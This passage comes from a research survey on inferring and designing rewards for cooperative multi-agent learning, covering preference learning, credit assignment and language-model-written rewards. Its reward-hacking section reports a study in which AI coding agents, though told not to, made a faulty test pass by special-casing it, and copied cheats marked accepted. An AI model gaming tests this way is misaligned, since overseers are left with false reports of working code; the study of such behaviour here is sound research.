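Wu and colleagues model each agent as forming a theory of mind, a set of beliefs about what its teammate wants. Many other methods assume that teammates know each other's rewards from the start, which is unrealistic for people who have just met.

The observer first writes several possible reward profiles, such as one for an agent that cares only about its own tasks and one for an agent that only wants to help. After each action, the method raises the probability of the profiles that made the action likely. It then infers each agent's reward separately, using these changing probabilities to simulate what the agent expected its teammate to do.

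The researchers tested the method on a simulated rescue by a medic and an explorer, who had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. They gave each agent a known reward, recorded 16 episodes of 25 steps and tried to recover the rewards. The table shows the explorer's results when the possible profiles for its teammate were the medic's true reward, the opposite of that reward and no goal at all:

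| What the explorer's reward counts | True weight | Inferred weight | Count per episode with true reward | Count per episode with inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a teammate calling for help | 0.25 | 0.62 | 6.50 | 6.45 |
| Searching unknown locations | 0.25 | 0.21 | 6.59 | 6.34 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2.94 | 2.63 |

The behaviour is very similar, but the inferred reward gives evacuation about a third of its true weight. This hardly matters in the same building, but the two rewards could lead to different decisions in a building where the explorer had to choose between answering a call and evacuating someone.

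The method also worked when the profiles left out the true reward, and when the recorded agents had to learn about each other during the task. It failed when each agent was assumed to have a teammate with the opposite goals, because the inferred weights never settled, so the choice of profiles matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues also supplied the list of things the agents might be rewarded for, such as evacuating victims, so the method did not have to find them in an unlabelled state.

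#### Adding a sentence to the recording

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of separate rewards by treating the team as one agent with one goal. A person and a robot move through a maze of locked doors to collect one of four coloured gems. At the start, the person may ask the robot for something, such as a blue key.

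The observer begins with equal probabilities for the four gems. It then multiplies each probability by how likely a team seeking that gem would be to give this instruction and take these actions. A language model estimates the likelihood of the instruction. The table gives the average probability of the correct gem over 20 recordings:

| Evidence | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and an instruction | 64% | 65% | 99% |
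| Actions alone | 25% | 55% | 98% |

A single sentence helped the observer a lot early on, but by the end it could reach almost the same answer from actions alone. This is encouraging for cases where nobody can describe the goal. However, the observer had only four goals to choose from and assumed that the team was acting nearly optimally. Ying and colleagues noticed that its conclusions could change if the person stood still for a few extra steps.

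### What recordings of the two-pad room can settle

The important question about any set of recordings is whether they single out one reward or leave several equally possible (*identifiability*). In the two-pad room, an observer who sees the 24 numbers without labels could first look for on/off entries that have the same value whenever the team succeeds.

Suppose the 17 irrelevant entries behave like independent fair coins. The chance that one of them has the same value in $k$ successes is $2 \times (1/2)^k$, so the expected number that still look relevant is

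$$17 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}.$$

After one success, all 17 look relevant. After six, the expected number that still look relevant is $17/32$, or about 0.5, and there is a 58% chance that none do. A few successes are therefore enough to discard almost all the irrelevant entries. But real entries are rarely independent coin flips, and if a light in the room was on in every recording, no number of recordings would rule it out.

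The three entries that remain are on in every success: pad A, pad B and the door. There are eight ways to choose which of them the goal requires. Failures rule out three of these. The goal can't be pad A alone or pad B alone, because robots have stood on one pad without succeeding, and it can't be nothing at all. Five possibilities are left:

- the door is open
- both pads are pressed
- pad A is pressed and the door is open
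- pad B is pressed and the door is open
- both pads are pressed and the door is open.

Adding more recordings to the six successes won't rule out any of the five candidate goals. The door opens exactly when both pads are pressed, so all five goals are met in every natural success and missed in every natural failure.

#### Wedging the door open

To separate them, someone has to interfere with the room. They could wedge the door open before the team starts, or jam it shut, and watch what the team does:

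| What the team wants | Door wedged open | Door jammed shut |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | Has nothing to do | Cannot succeed |
| Both pads pressed | Goes to both pads | Goes to both pads |
| Pad A pressed and door open | Sends a robot to A | Cannot succeed |
| Pad B pressed and door open | Sends a robot to B | Cannot succeed |
| Both pads pressed and door open | Goes to both pads | Cannot succeed |

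Wedging the door open leaves only one thing unknown, which is whether a team that goes to both pads also cares about the door. We can find that out by jamming the door shut.

This test works for people who understand the room. Robots trained in the normal room might go to the pads even with the door already open, because they had no reason to do anything else in training. The observer would then conclude that they wanted to press the pads. Asking the user whether an open door with empty pads counts as a success would be more reliable.

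#### When the remaining doubt matters

If the aim is only to train another team for the same room, the observer can pick any of the five goals, because they all reward the same behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli describe earlier work in which the standard is to find a feasible set of rewards, all equivalent for the intended use, rather than a single reward.

The candidates stop being equivalent if the next room has a handle that opens the door at once but disables the pads. Suppose reaching the pads takes five steps longer and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the user wants the door open, pulling the handle earns 1 and going to the pads earns 0.59. If the user has any of the other four goals, pulling the handle earns nothing and going to the pads still earns 0.59.

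Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the option whose worst-case loss across the feasible set of rewards is smallest. Going to the pads loses at most 0.41, whereas pulling the handle could lose 0.59, so of these two plans the team should go to the pads. If a possible loss of 0.41 is too much, the designer needs more evidence about the reward.

#### Learning from imperfect teams

Failures were useful in the two-pad room because they ruled out three candidates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a similar result for single agents, in which additional suboptimal demonstrations shrink the set of feasible rewards. But the observer has to know something about how good each demonstration was. An observer who mistook the failures for expert work would infer the wrong reward.

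Demonstrators may also improve during the recording. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a learner whose average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can identify the best action with little error over time. In the simplest case, the observer can just guess that the learner's latest action is the best one. However, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover how good the other actions are, because a learner can do well without revealing how bad its rejected options were.

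The observer can recover more if the learner chooses each action with a probability that reflects its estimated value. Counting the learner's actions then gives a good estimate of the whole reward, up to a constant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved these results for one learner, and a team whose members are all learning would probably be harder to interpret. Even if the results also hold for teams, recordings of beginners might show that a team prefers to keep its medic alive, but not how many minutes of delay it would accept to do so.

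### Reading preferences from the state of the world

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how a robot can infer what people wanted from a single state that their actions produced, without any recordings of those actions. If someone has been walking around a room for an hour and a vase in the middle is still intact, they probably took care not to break it. A robot told only to cross the room can therefore infer that it should go round the vase.

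For each possible reward, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways a person pursuing that reward could have acted that lead to the present state. It assumes that the person acted roughly rationally, and that the robot knows how long they had been acting, how actions change the world and which features might matter.

The method learns only from states that would be unlikely if nobody cared about them. If the vase is in a far corner that the person never had reason to visit, finding it intact gives no evidence about their preferences.

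The same problem arises in the two-pad room. Suppose an observer arrives after two robots have had plenty of time to do what they wanted. If the robots have no preference, treat their positions as random, which gives a 2 in 625 chance of finding the door open:

| What the observer finds | Chance if they want it open | Chance if they want it shut | Chance if they don't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 100% | 0% | 0.3% |
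| Door shut | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

An open door is strong evidence that the robots wanted it open. A shut door rules that out, but it is little evidence of whether they want it shut or don't care. The method would therefore be of little help to a user who wants the door kept shut, even though it is already shut.

The experiments in the 2019 paper used small simulated worlds and one person. With a team, the observer would also have to consider who might have done what, and the number of possible histories would grow quickly. Unlike a user who supplies a goal state, the person never says the present state is desirable, so the observer also has to decide which parts of it are accidents.

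### Asking people to compare team behaviour

People who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to judge it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two recordings, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and says which is better. The usual Bradley-Terry model takes the probability that they prefer the first to be

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t).$$

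If the first recording's total reward is 2 higher than the second's, the model gives an 88% probability that the person chooses it. Training adjusts $r$ to make the person's actual choices as likely as possible. Lin and colleagues used the same probability model for comparisons made by a language model, but these were between single states, seen from each agent's point of view, rather than recordings.

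A single comparison of two recordings provides little information, because it only rules out rewards that rank them the other way. Knowing how often people prefer one recording is more useful, because it fixes the difference between their total rewards. Even then, many different rewards for the individual steps could produce that difference.

#### Why a comparison doesn't assign credit

With a team, there is a further ambiguity. Suppose the team's reward is the sum of a reward for each robot, $r = r_1 + r_2$. For any function $h$ of the state and actions, the rewards

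$$r_1 + h \quad \text{and} \quad r_2 - h$$

have the same sum and therefore predict exactly the same preferences. The first robot could receive all the credit for opening the door, or the second could, or they could share it. No number of comparisons of whole-team behaviour can choose between these divisions.

Comparisons can still show how one robot affects the team if the recordings differ only in what that robot does. For example, both robots might reach their pads in one recording, while in the other the first robot does the same but the second stays in its corner. A preference for the recording in which both reach their pads shows that the second robot's move helped, which is the kind of information a difference reward provides. Ordinary pairs usually differ in what both robots do, so the designer would have to create suitable pairs deliberately.

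#### Teams of a person and an AI agent

*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) applies preference learning to a team in which the person both takes part in the task and judges the results. The AI agent receives no task reward and has to use the person's comparisons to learn what they want from the team.

The researchers used pre-programmed policies and automatic judgments instead of people. They varied whether the simulated partner followed one policy or switched between three, and how much of its behaviour the agent could see during training. The tasks included overtaking on a simulated motorway and moving a robot when the agent and its partner shared control of the joints.

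Three learning algorithms did best when the simulated person followed a single policy and the agent could see the person's actions throughout training. Performance fell when the person switched policies, especially for a running robot that neither partner could control alone. It was much worse when the agent couldn't see the person's actions and filled in random ones, and it fell sharply in another test when the agent lost access to those actions partway through training. This is probably because a judgment of the team's behaviour depends on both partners, so random actions for one make it hard to learn what the other should do. These results come from three runs per condition.

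The researchers also asked 20 people to make soup with a helper agent in a version of Overcooked. Everyone succeeded when they followed a fixed plan, taking 46 seconds on average. When they could choose how to respond to the helper, they took 93 seconds and found the task more demanding. Six people adapted by taking the bowl the helper had passed them, but only two finished. All ten who kept to their own approach and fetched a bowl themselves succeeded.

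The study suggests that an AI agent should learn a person's way of working instead of requiring the person to adapt. But ignoring the helper worked only because a person could finish this task alone. It would fail in Forced Coordination or the two-pad room. Participants also didn't train an agent with comparisons, so the study offers more evidence about why preferences matter than about how well people can express them. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not be able to provide a policy, or stay available throughout training, as their best case requires.

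### Dividing up one final score

Sometimes a program can score the finished episode, but the agents receive the score only at the end. Several methods learn to divide that score among the steps and agents by inferring what each contributed. They cannot discover an objective that the program doesn't score. If the program gives 1 for opening the door, they will work out which moves helped to open it, even if the user wanted something else. LaRe, which combines scores written by a language model, has the same limit.

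#### TAR2

*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces TAR2 (Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution). A neural network examines a finished episode and gives agent $i$ at step $t$ the reward

$$r_{i,t} = w'_{i,t}\, w_t\, R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the final score. The weights $w_t$ divide the score among the steps and add up to 1. The weights $w'_{i,t}$ divide each step's portion among the agents and also add up to 1. If the team scores 10, a step with a weight of 0.2 receives 2 points, and an agent responsible for three-quarters of that step receives 1.5.

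The method assumes that the score is a sum of contributions from agents and steps. This is reasonable for a total of damage and kills, but less so for the two-pad room, where a robot on a pad adds nothing to the score unless the other robot is also on one.

The paper argues that TAR2 is a form of potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof sets $\gamma$ to 1 and uses a potential that depends on the final score and the weights so far. The same state can occur in both good and bad episodes, so this potential doesn't depend on the state alone. It also isn't zero at the end of the episode, so each agent keeps a leftover reward equal to its share of the final score.

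That leftover can change which plan an agent prefers. The paper defines the new reward as the original one plus the agent's share:

| Plan | Team's score | Agent's share of the credit | Agent's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 50% | $10 + 5 = 15$ |
| Second | 8 | 90% | $8 + 7.2 = 15.2$ |

The agent does better under the second plan even though the team does worse. The problem disappears if an agent's share stays the same whatever it does, but then the method would not reward it for contributing more. The claimed guarantee therefore needs conditions that the proof does not establish.

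TAR2 may still help in practice. In a SMAClite battle of five marines against six, teams trained with it did better than teams that received the score at the end of the episode or spread evenly over it. Teams trained with the benchmark's hand-designed dense reward did better still. The researchers trained the redistribution network on 2,000 episodes before using it, which they found improved the results.

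#### IMAP

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) introduces IMAP, a method that turns final scores into comparisons. IMAP treats the higher-scoring of two finished episodes as the preferred one, so nobody has to judge them, and fits a reward to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry model.

For each agent, the method learns $q_i$, a value for the agent's observation and action, and $v_i$, a value for an observation alone. The agent's reward for a step is $q_i - \gamma v_i'$, where $v_i'$ is the value of the observation it receives next.

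The team's learned reward is a weighted average of these individual rewards. A shared critic evaluates the team using the average, while each agent learns mainly from its own part.

IMAP needs episodes with different scores because it discards ties. If a team receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and has never won, every pair of episodes is a tie. IMAP can therefore make better use of early wins, but the team still has to find its first win some other way.

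Bui and colleagues tested IMAP on nine randomised StarCraft battles from SMACv2, with only a win or loss at the end of each episode. They ran each method with five seeds for 10 million steps. Averaging their win rates over the nine battles gives:

| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| MAPPO with the final result alone | 9.8% |
| A reward learned from comparisons, same signal for every agent | 22.3% |
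| IMAP's reward model, same signal for every agent | 30.6% |
| IMAP with separate signals for each agent | 32.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning a step-by-step reward, and giving each agent its own signal adds only about two points. In individual battles, separate signals added 0.5 to 3.7 points, often less than the spread between seeds. The gain was larger in some robot-control tasks. For a hopping robot, separate signals raised the average return from 296 to 361, whereas switching from the simpler reward model to IMAP's made almost no difference.

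Bui and colleagues also compared IMAP with TAR2 in three SMAClite battles, where the final score was the sum of the usual dense rewards. IMAP had the higher average in two battles and TAR2 in the third.

An agent's action can change the rewards its teammates receive later, so improving its own part of the reward may not improve the total. For IMAP, Bui and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error when each agent's $v_i$ stays close to the average of its $q_i$, apart from a constant difference. The proof applies when each update uses the complete future return, but the experiments gave less weight to distant rewards. The proof is also about the learned team reward, which may differ from the real score because the comparisons record which episode scored higher but not by how much.

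In a small test with two agents and four decisions, the researchers changed the agents' individual values while keeping the team's learned reward exactly the same, and the agents' learning updates still changed. The total alone is therefore not enough, because the ambiguity in how it is split between the agents ($r_1 + h$ and $r_2 - h$) affects what they learn.

The same approach could help find an unknown objective if a person, instead of a program, ranked the episodes. The person's rankings would then have to supply everything the final score provides in IMAP, including what counts as a win. O-MAPL, an earlier method by the same researchers, learns from preferences using a fixed collection of recordings.

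## Where the approaches disagree and what the tests show

Most of these experiments compare an approach against a baseline without shaping, an older method, or a weaker version of itself. Their tasks and training budgets also differ too much to rank the approaches by published scores. Researchers also disagree on more basic questions, such as how much the words in an environment contribute.

### Do the words do the work?

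Du et al. and Li et al. credit much of their results to a language model's common sense about words such as "cow" and "onion". If they are right, removing those words should make the results much worse. The goal-reaching experiments suggest otherwise, since ICRL won StarCraft battles without any text. The words may instead help mainly by revealing which famous benchmark the model is dealing with.

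#### Removing a running commentary

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaping rewards for single agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, which is harder, the agent has to search for a key and a locked door.

Each reward program could read the agent's position, what it was carrying, the number of steps so far and `event_text`, a short description of what had just happened. The researchers trained an agent briefly on each reward, and the language model used the results to revise it up to three times. They then repeated the experiment without `event_text`, removing it from both the prompt and the program's inputs. The table shows average success rates over five seeds:

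| Task | With event text | Without event text |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8 by 8 grid) | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| KeyCorridor | 55.2% | 86.8% |

Removing the text made almost no difference in DoorKey, where a change in what the agent is carrying already shows that it has picked up the key. In KeyCorridor, agents did much better without the text. After reading the generated code, Wang and colleagues suggested that event descriptions can lead the model to write rewards that are too specific.

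But the KeyCorridor difference may be mostly chance. In the main experiment, which had ten seeds, the version with event text averaged 86.7%, so two runs of the same method differed by as much as the two columns in the table. Other reruns with the standard settings averaged 40%, 53% and 71%. The language model writes new rewards each time, and some are far better than others.

The test also left most of the words in place. The programs still had variables called `agent_pos` and `carrying`, and the prompt still described the task. The result therefore shows that a model given descriptive names may not need a running commentary, but it doesn't show that the model would work without those names.

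Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that advice about rewards can matter more. They varied the information that the model received when it revised a reward:

| Information for the revision | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Scores and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Scores, the list and warnings about the current reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

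In KeyCorridor, most of the improvement came with the list of mistakes to avoid, such as bonuses that accumulate at every step. Adding warnings about the current reward produced a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. Variable names cannot provide such advice, and the experts studied by Booth and colleagues could also have benefited from it.

#### Replacing the names

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested the names more directly. In this method, a language model writes a *world model*, a program that predicts a single agent's next observation and reward. A planner uses the program to choose actions. The method doesn't design rewards, but the language model still has to work out what the entries in a state mean. For each MiniGrid task, the language model received ten recordings, a description and a code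 template that named types of object, such as `key` and `lava`.

When the researchers replaced the meaningful names with less informative labels, the average reward fell across the five tasks. A rival method, which could see the hidden state during training, lost less and sometimes did better with the new labels. Six and colleagues suggest that access to the hidden state made up for the missing names and that some of the original names may have been misleading. Chance may also have played a part, since the tests used only ten seeds and the results varied widely.

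They then changed the names and the description separately in Block, a task they had built themselves. A gripper has to stack six numbered blocks in order, but it sees only the stack in front of it and the block it is holding. The table shows how often the language model's first program matched the real task in every possible state:

| Change to the prompt | Programs | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
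| None | 50 | 36% |
| Generic class names | 20 | 55% |
| Neutral sentence in place of the task description | 10 | 10% |

The second row doesn't show that generic names help, because 14 of 25 programs (56%) were exactly right when the researchers kept the original names but varied the random seed. Removing the description did more damage, and only 30% of the resulting programs ran. In MiniGrid, removing the description lowered the average reward from 0.59 to 0 in a task with a wall of lava and from 0.36 to 0.24 in a task with a locked door, although the tests without a description had only three seeds.

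A good description can therefore make up for uninformative names, at least in Block. In the two-pad room, too, the names `x7` and `x12` would hardly matter if a manual explained that entries 7 and 12 were the pads.

#### Finding patterns without a description

A language model can also infer what some of the data represents. Six and colleagues gave a model only sequences of actions and observations, with no task name, description or rewards. In the locked-door task, the model usually identified which numbers stood for the key and the closed and open doors. In Block, it identified the stacks and the actions that picked up and put down blocks.

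However, it never identified the lava as dangerous, labelling it an "unclear entity". The recordings showed where the lava was but left out the rewards and the signal that an episode had ended, so they contained no evidence that touching the lava was bad.

The test most like the two-pad room used Minesweeper, with each observation given as a list of 13 on/off numbers. In two of three runs, the model detected that exactly four of the numbers were always on, but it never identified the game. Even with the original class names, it misidentified Minesweeper as a card-matching game in one run.

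A language model with enough recordings of the two-pad room might detect that one entry comes on exactly when two others are on together. It could name all three sensibly, but it would still have no way to determine whether anyone wanted the first entry on.

#### Recognising a famous benchmark

Language models' training data probably includes text about Overcooked, StarCraft and MiniGrid, and may include their source code. A model that writes a good reward for Overcooked could be relying on this data instead of interpreting the variables it is given.

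Renaming things does not rule this out. After Six and colleagues replaced the names in MiniGrid, the output still mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of their method's 50 runs. The model must have recognized it from other features of the prompt, perhaps the list of actions or the layout of the observations. The researchers note that a model can mention a benchmark without relying on prior knowledge of it.

Changing the rules of a familiar game is a better test. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, did this with Wordle, where coloured tiles show how close a guess is to a hidden word. They asked a language model which of two positions showed more progress and trained a reward on its answers. For ordinary Wordle, this reward almost exactly matched each position's long-term value under a nearly perfect strategy.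 When the researchers changed what the colours meant, the model's feedback matched the true values very poorly. Newer models may adapt better, but the experiment shows that a model can score well on a familiar game because it relies on the usual rules.

Memorization doesn't fully explain the results either. Programs that Six and colleagues' model wrote in a single attempt won 8% of episodes in the lava task and 5% in a task with four rooms. After the method tested and revised its programs against recorded observations and played a few episodes, it won 83% and 80%. If the model had simply reproduced memorized programs that worked, they would not have needed so much correction.

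All the experiments that removed or replaced words involved single agents. The nearest evidence on teams comes from ALEM, where coordination rules and cues helped a team of language models, and from LAMARL, where the language model rarely wrote correct code without ready-made helper functions. Neither result isolates the effect of names. A direct test would compare teams trained on rewards that a language model wrote for an unfamiliar cooperative task, once with the task's variable names and once without them.

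### Does any approach do without human meaning?

ICRL used no text and no shaping reward, but it still needed somebody to find the enemies' health in the state. Every other approach also has a point at which a person supplies meaning:

| Approach | What a person supplies | What that means in the two-pad room |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | A task reward and a score for every state | A check for the open door, and which entries are the pads |
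| Manuals and captions | Text explaining the task, and a captioner or documentation for the state | A sentence about the pads, and the meaning of the relevant entries |
| Generated reward programs | Readable code or named signals, and usually a task reward for choosing between programs | The lines of code that open the door and give the reward |
| Goal states | An example of success and a goal mapping | An observation with the door open, and which entry is the door |
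| Demonstrations | Recordings, and some idea of how good each one is | Several successes and a few failures |
| Comparisons | Judgments about which recording is better | Someone who can see the room and knows what they want |

The table covers two kinds of knowledge: what the team should achieve and what the numbers in the state represent. Every approach needs somebody to say or show what the team should achieve. Even methods that find their own subgoals, such as MASER and LAGMA, take the objective from a task reward that somebody has already written.

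A user can more easily manage without knowing what the numbers represent. A person can watch two recordings and prefer the one in which the door opens without knowing which number represents the door. A user can also copy a successful observation as the goal without understanding it, but the goal is then much harder to reach because all the irrelevant numbers have to match too.

Reward programs depend more on labels. Klissarov and colleagues tested generated code on robot tasks that the agent observed as images. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 0% without an expert demonstration and 79% with one. When Llama 3, a smaller model, wrote code that used the robot's own position readings, the success rate was 0% without background knowledge about the task and 10% with it. Current models would probably do better, but in these tests the code succeeded only when people supplied extra information.

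The same researchers compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model, keeping the learning setup the same within each domain. The model could choose the better of two observations, give a score, write code, or supply sentence vectors for measuring how close an observation was to the goal. They tested each method on web forms, Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a robot arm. Only choosing the better observation worked in all four domains, and sentence vectors gave the worst results overall.

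This result supports Lin and colleagues' decision to build team rewards from comparisons. It also suggests some caution about ELLM's use of cosine similarity, although ELLM had the easier job of comparing captions of single steps with specific suggested goals. Each task in the experiment had only one agent, so the experiment didn't test whether a comparison can distinguish one teammate's contribution from another's.

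#### Cost, reuse and guarantees

The number of calls to a language model ranges from three for LEMAE to 155 for GARDEN, and Lin and colleagues needed 4,400 ranked pairs of states for Two-Switch. Hand-written rewards need no calls, but their designers usually go through several rounds of trial and error.

Training often takes more resources than the calls. The method of Wang and colleagues uses at most 1,500 short test episodes to improve a reward, then 3,000 to train the final agent. This was worthwhile in DoorKey, where their method reached a success rate of 97.6%, compared with 4.7% for an agent trained for the full 4,500 episodes with no shaping reward. But in FourRooms, where the agent only has to find a goal in one of four rooms, the bare task reward gave the best result, with a success rate of 27%, compared with 18% to 23% for hand-written and generated shaping rewards. A designer should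 therefore check that the task needs a better shaping reward before developing one.

The evidence for reward programs is strongest on reuse, since GARDEN's programs raised scores in new kitchens and new battles. A potential that refers to specific positions in a list would need rewriting if the list changed. A goal state has to suit the new map, and an inferred reward may give the wrong weight to choices the original team never faced.

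A small gap in the recordings can have large effects even when the task stays the same. In Block, the recordings never showed what happened when the gripper tried to move past the end of the row, so a program in which it stayed put fitted them as well as one in which it reappeared at the other end. Two of ten runs began with the wrong version and never scored. Across all the runs, episodes that used an incorrect program received no reward, while episodes that used an exact program averaged 0.257.

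In the lava task, half of the runs also ended with an incorrect program, which treated lava as a wall that blocks the agent instead of something that ends the episode. The mistake did little harm because the planner avoided lava either way. The average reward was 0.457 with these programs and 0.514 with exact ones. The mistake could become serious if the user later wanted to know which routes were dangerous.

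Only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of a team's joint policies, and even with it the team may settle on a poor equilibrium. Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards have no such guarantee.

A designer without any labels could still help by judging outcomes. If a method trained a successful team in the two-pad room from the unlabelled list and a few dozen yes/no judgments, that would show that people need to know what they want but not what the numbers represent.

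### Does stating the goal in words prevent reward hacking?

Su and colleagues argue that language preserves a person's intention better than a weighted sum of rewards. A plain instruction to open the door does seem harder to misread than a bonus for stepping on pads. But reinforcement learning trains a team on rewards computed by a program, not on the instruction itself, and the program can be wrong even if the instruction was clear.

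In Wang and colleagues' DoorKey example, a language model received a description of the task in words but wrote a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps therefore give as much reward as the game's maximum for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. This is the same sort of loop as taking turns on the pads, except that a language model wrote the bonus.

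Their method looks for such loops by checking for a high shaped reward and a low success rate, which requires a reliable measure of success. In tests on simulated running robots, which had no yes/no measure of success, the check reported reward hacking every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward.

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that large models trained on internet text have not solved the problem of exploited rewards. The researchers chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. Experiments with language-model agents provide better evidence, because these agents can read and understand a rule against cheating.

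#### Programming agents that know the rule

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass tests or write special cases for them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

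Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record was empty in the first round, so no agent could copy a cheat. Even so, 33% of the agents in teams cheated in that round, compared with 7% of those working alone.

The team instructions contained an extra sentence stating that code would be labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Vaid tested this sentence separately:

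| Situation, with no teammates' work to see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the standard instructions | 7% |
| In a team, with the sentence about acceptance | 133 of 408 (33%) |
| Alone, with the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, without the sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The sentence therefore explains most of the gap. It told the agents how the system would judge their work, and many of them wrote code to satisfy that judgment, although the sentence did not permit cheating and the instructions still prohibited it.

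Teammates had more influence when agents could see a cheat to copy. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record then cheated too.

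Warnings from an honest teammate helped most when they came before the cheat had been approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labeled as accepted.

These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating also varied by programming problem. It spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents that worked on another followed the rule. A written rule can be enough for some models and tasks, but a designer can't assume it will be.

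Vaid is the sole author of this preprint, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Language models also made the final judgment on which submissions counted as cheating, although they were not told which condition each one came from.

#### What this means for trained teams

The experiment is directly relevant to language-model agents that receive their goals as instructions. Vaid's teams had a clear rule that every member could read, but a sentence about how the system labelled code led many of them to break it.

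Robots trained from scratch in the two-pad room can't read a rule or be influenced by the word "accepted", so a prohibition affects them only if somebody turns it into a penalty or a limit on their actions. Vaid's agents, by contrast, cheated because of what they read. Their networks stayed fixed during the experiment, so they were not learning from reward.

Bad behaviour can also spread through a trained team without any robot seeing and copying it. If all the robots share one policy network, a loop that one robot discovers changes the network that controls the others.

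Vaid's findings are most relevant to the language model that writes the reward. Its prompt may contain both a goal and an explanation of how the search will score its programs. If the score is faulty, the model might write a program that scores well but neglects the goal, much as Vaid's agents did. Vaid did not test reward design, so this is only a possibility.

As a test, researchers could give language models the same goal in words but vary what they are told about scoring. They would then train teams on the resulting programs and judge them with a separate check hidden from both the language model and the search. Vaid recommends a similar safeguard for programming teams, where code counts as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

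### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares all the approaches on the same cooperative tasks while changing only the words. Such a comparison would use one learning algorithm and give every approach the same total number of training steps, including any steps it spent searching for a reward. Each task would come in three versions:

- **Names intact:** the usual manual, captions and variable names.
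- **Names scrambled:** the same names attached to the wrong entries, so that `door_open` might refer to a light.
- **Names absent:** neutral labels such as `x7`, with no manual, captions or comments in the code.

Testing on a version of the environment with scrambled variable names would show whether a method checks the names against what happens in the environment. If `door_open` actually recorded whether the light was on, a language model that relied on the name would write a program that rewards the robots for turning on the light. A search that ranks programs by task reward should then reject that program. Methods that read source code would need an extra test without the code, because its logic would still reveal which entries belong together.

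The tasks should include Overcooked, a version of Overcooked with altered rules, and a new game that could not have been in any language model's training data. If removing the names does little harm to the results in Overcooked but ruins them in the new game, the models are probably relying on training data about Overcooked.

A designer who has played Overcooked knows that onions go in the pot, whatever the variables are called, so the researchers would also have to recruit designers who had seen only the unlabelled numbers to write potentials for the version without names. People who compare recordings would see the same video in every version, so their results would show how much this approach gains from avoiding the numbers altogether.

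The experiment would also need several independently written rewards for each condition. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards for DoorKey, using the same five training seeds for each. They estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in results, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%. GARDEN's final tests used only one reward per method, so they could not measure how much results vary between rewards.

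With ten rewards per condition and five training seeds for each, the five main approaches would need

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 10 \times 5 = 2{,}250$$

training runs across the three versions and three tasks. This counts demonstrations and comparisons as one approach. At five million steps per run, roughly what GARDEN used, the total is about 11 billion steps. Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO for 5 billion steps on Craftax-Coop alone, so this is a large experiment but not an unrealistic one. A search as long as GARDEN's would add at least 21 runs for each of its 90 rewards, so the researchers might have to use shorter searches.

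Finally, some of the users should want something the existing code does not reward, such as keeping the door shut in the two-pad room. The researchers would judge every team by how often the door stayed shut, using a check that none of the methods had access to.
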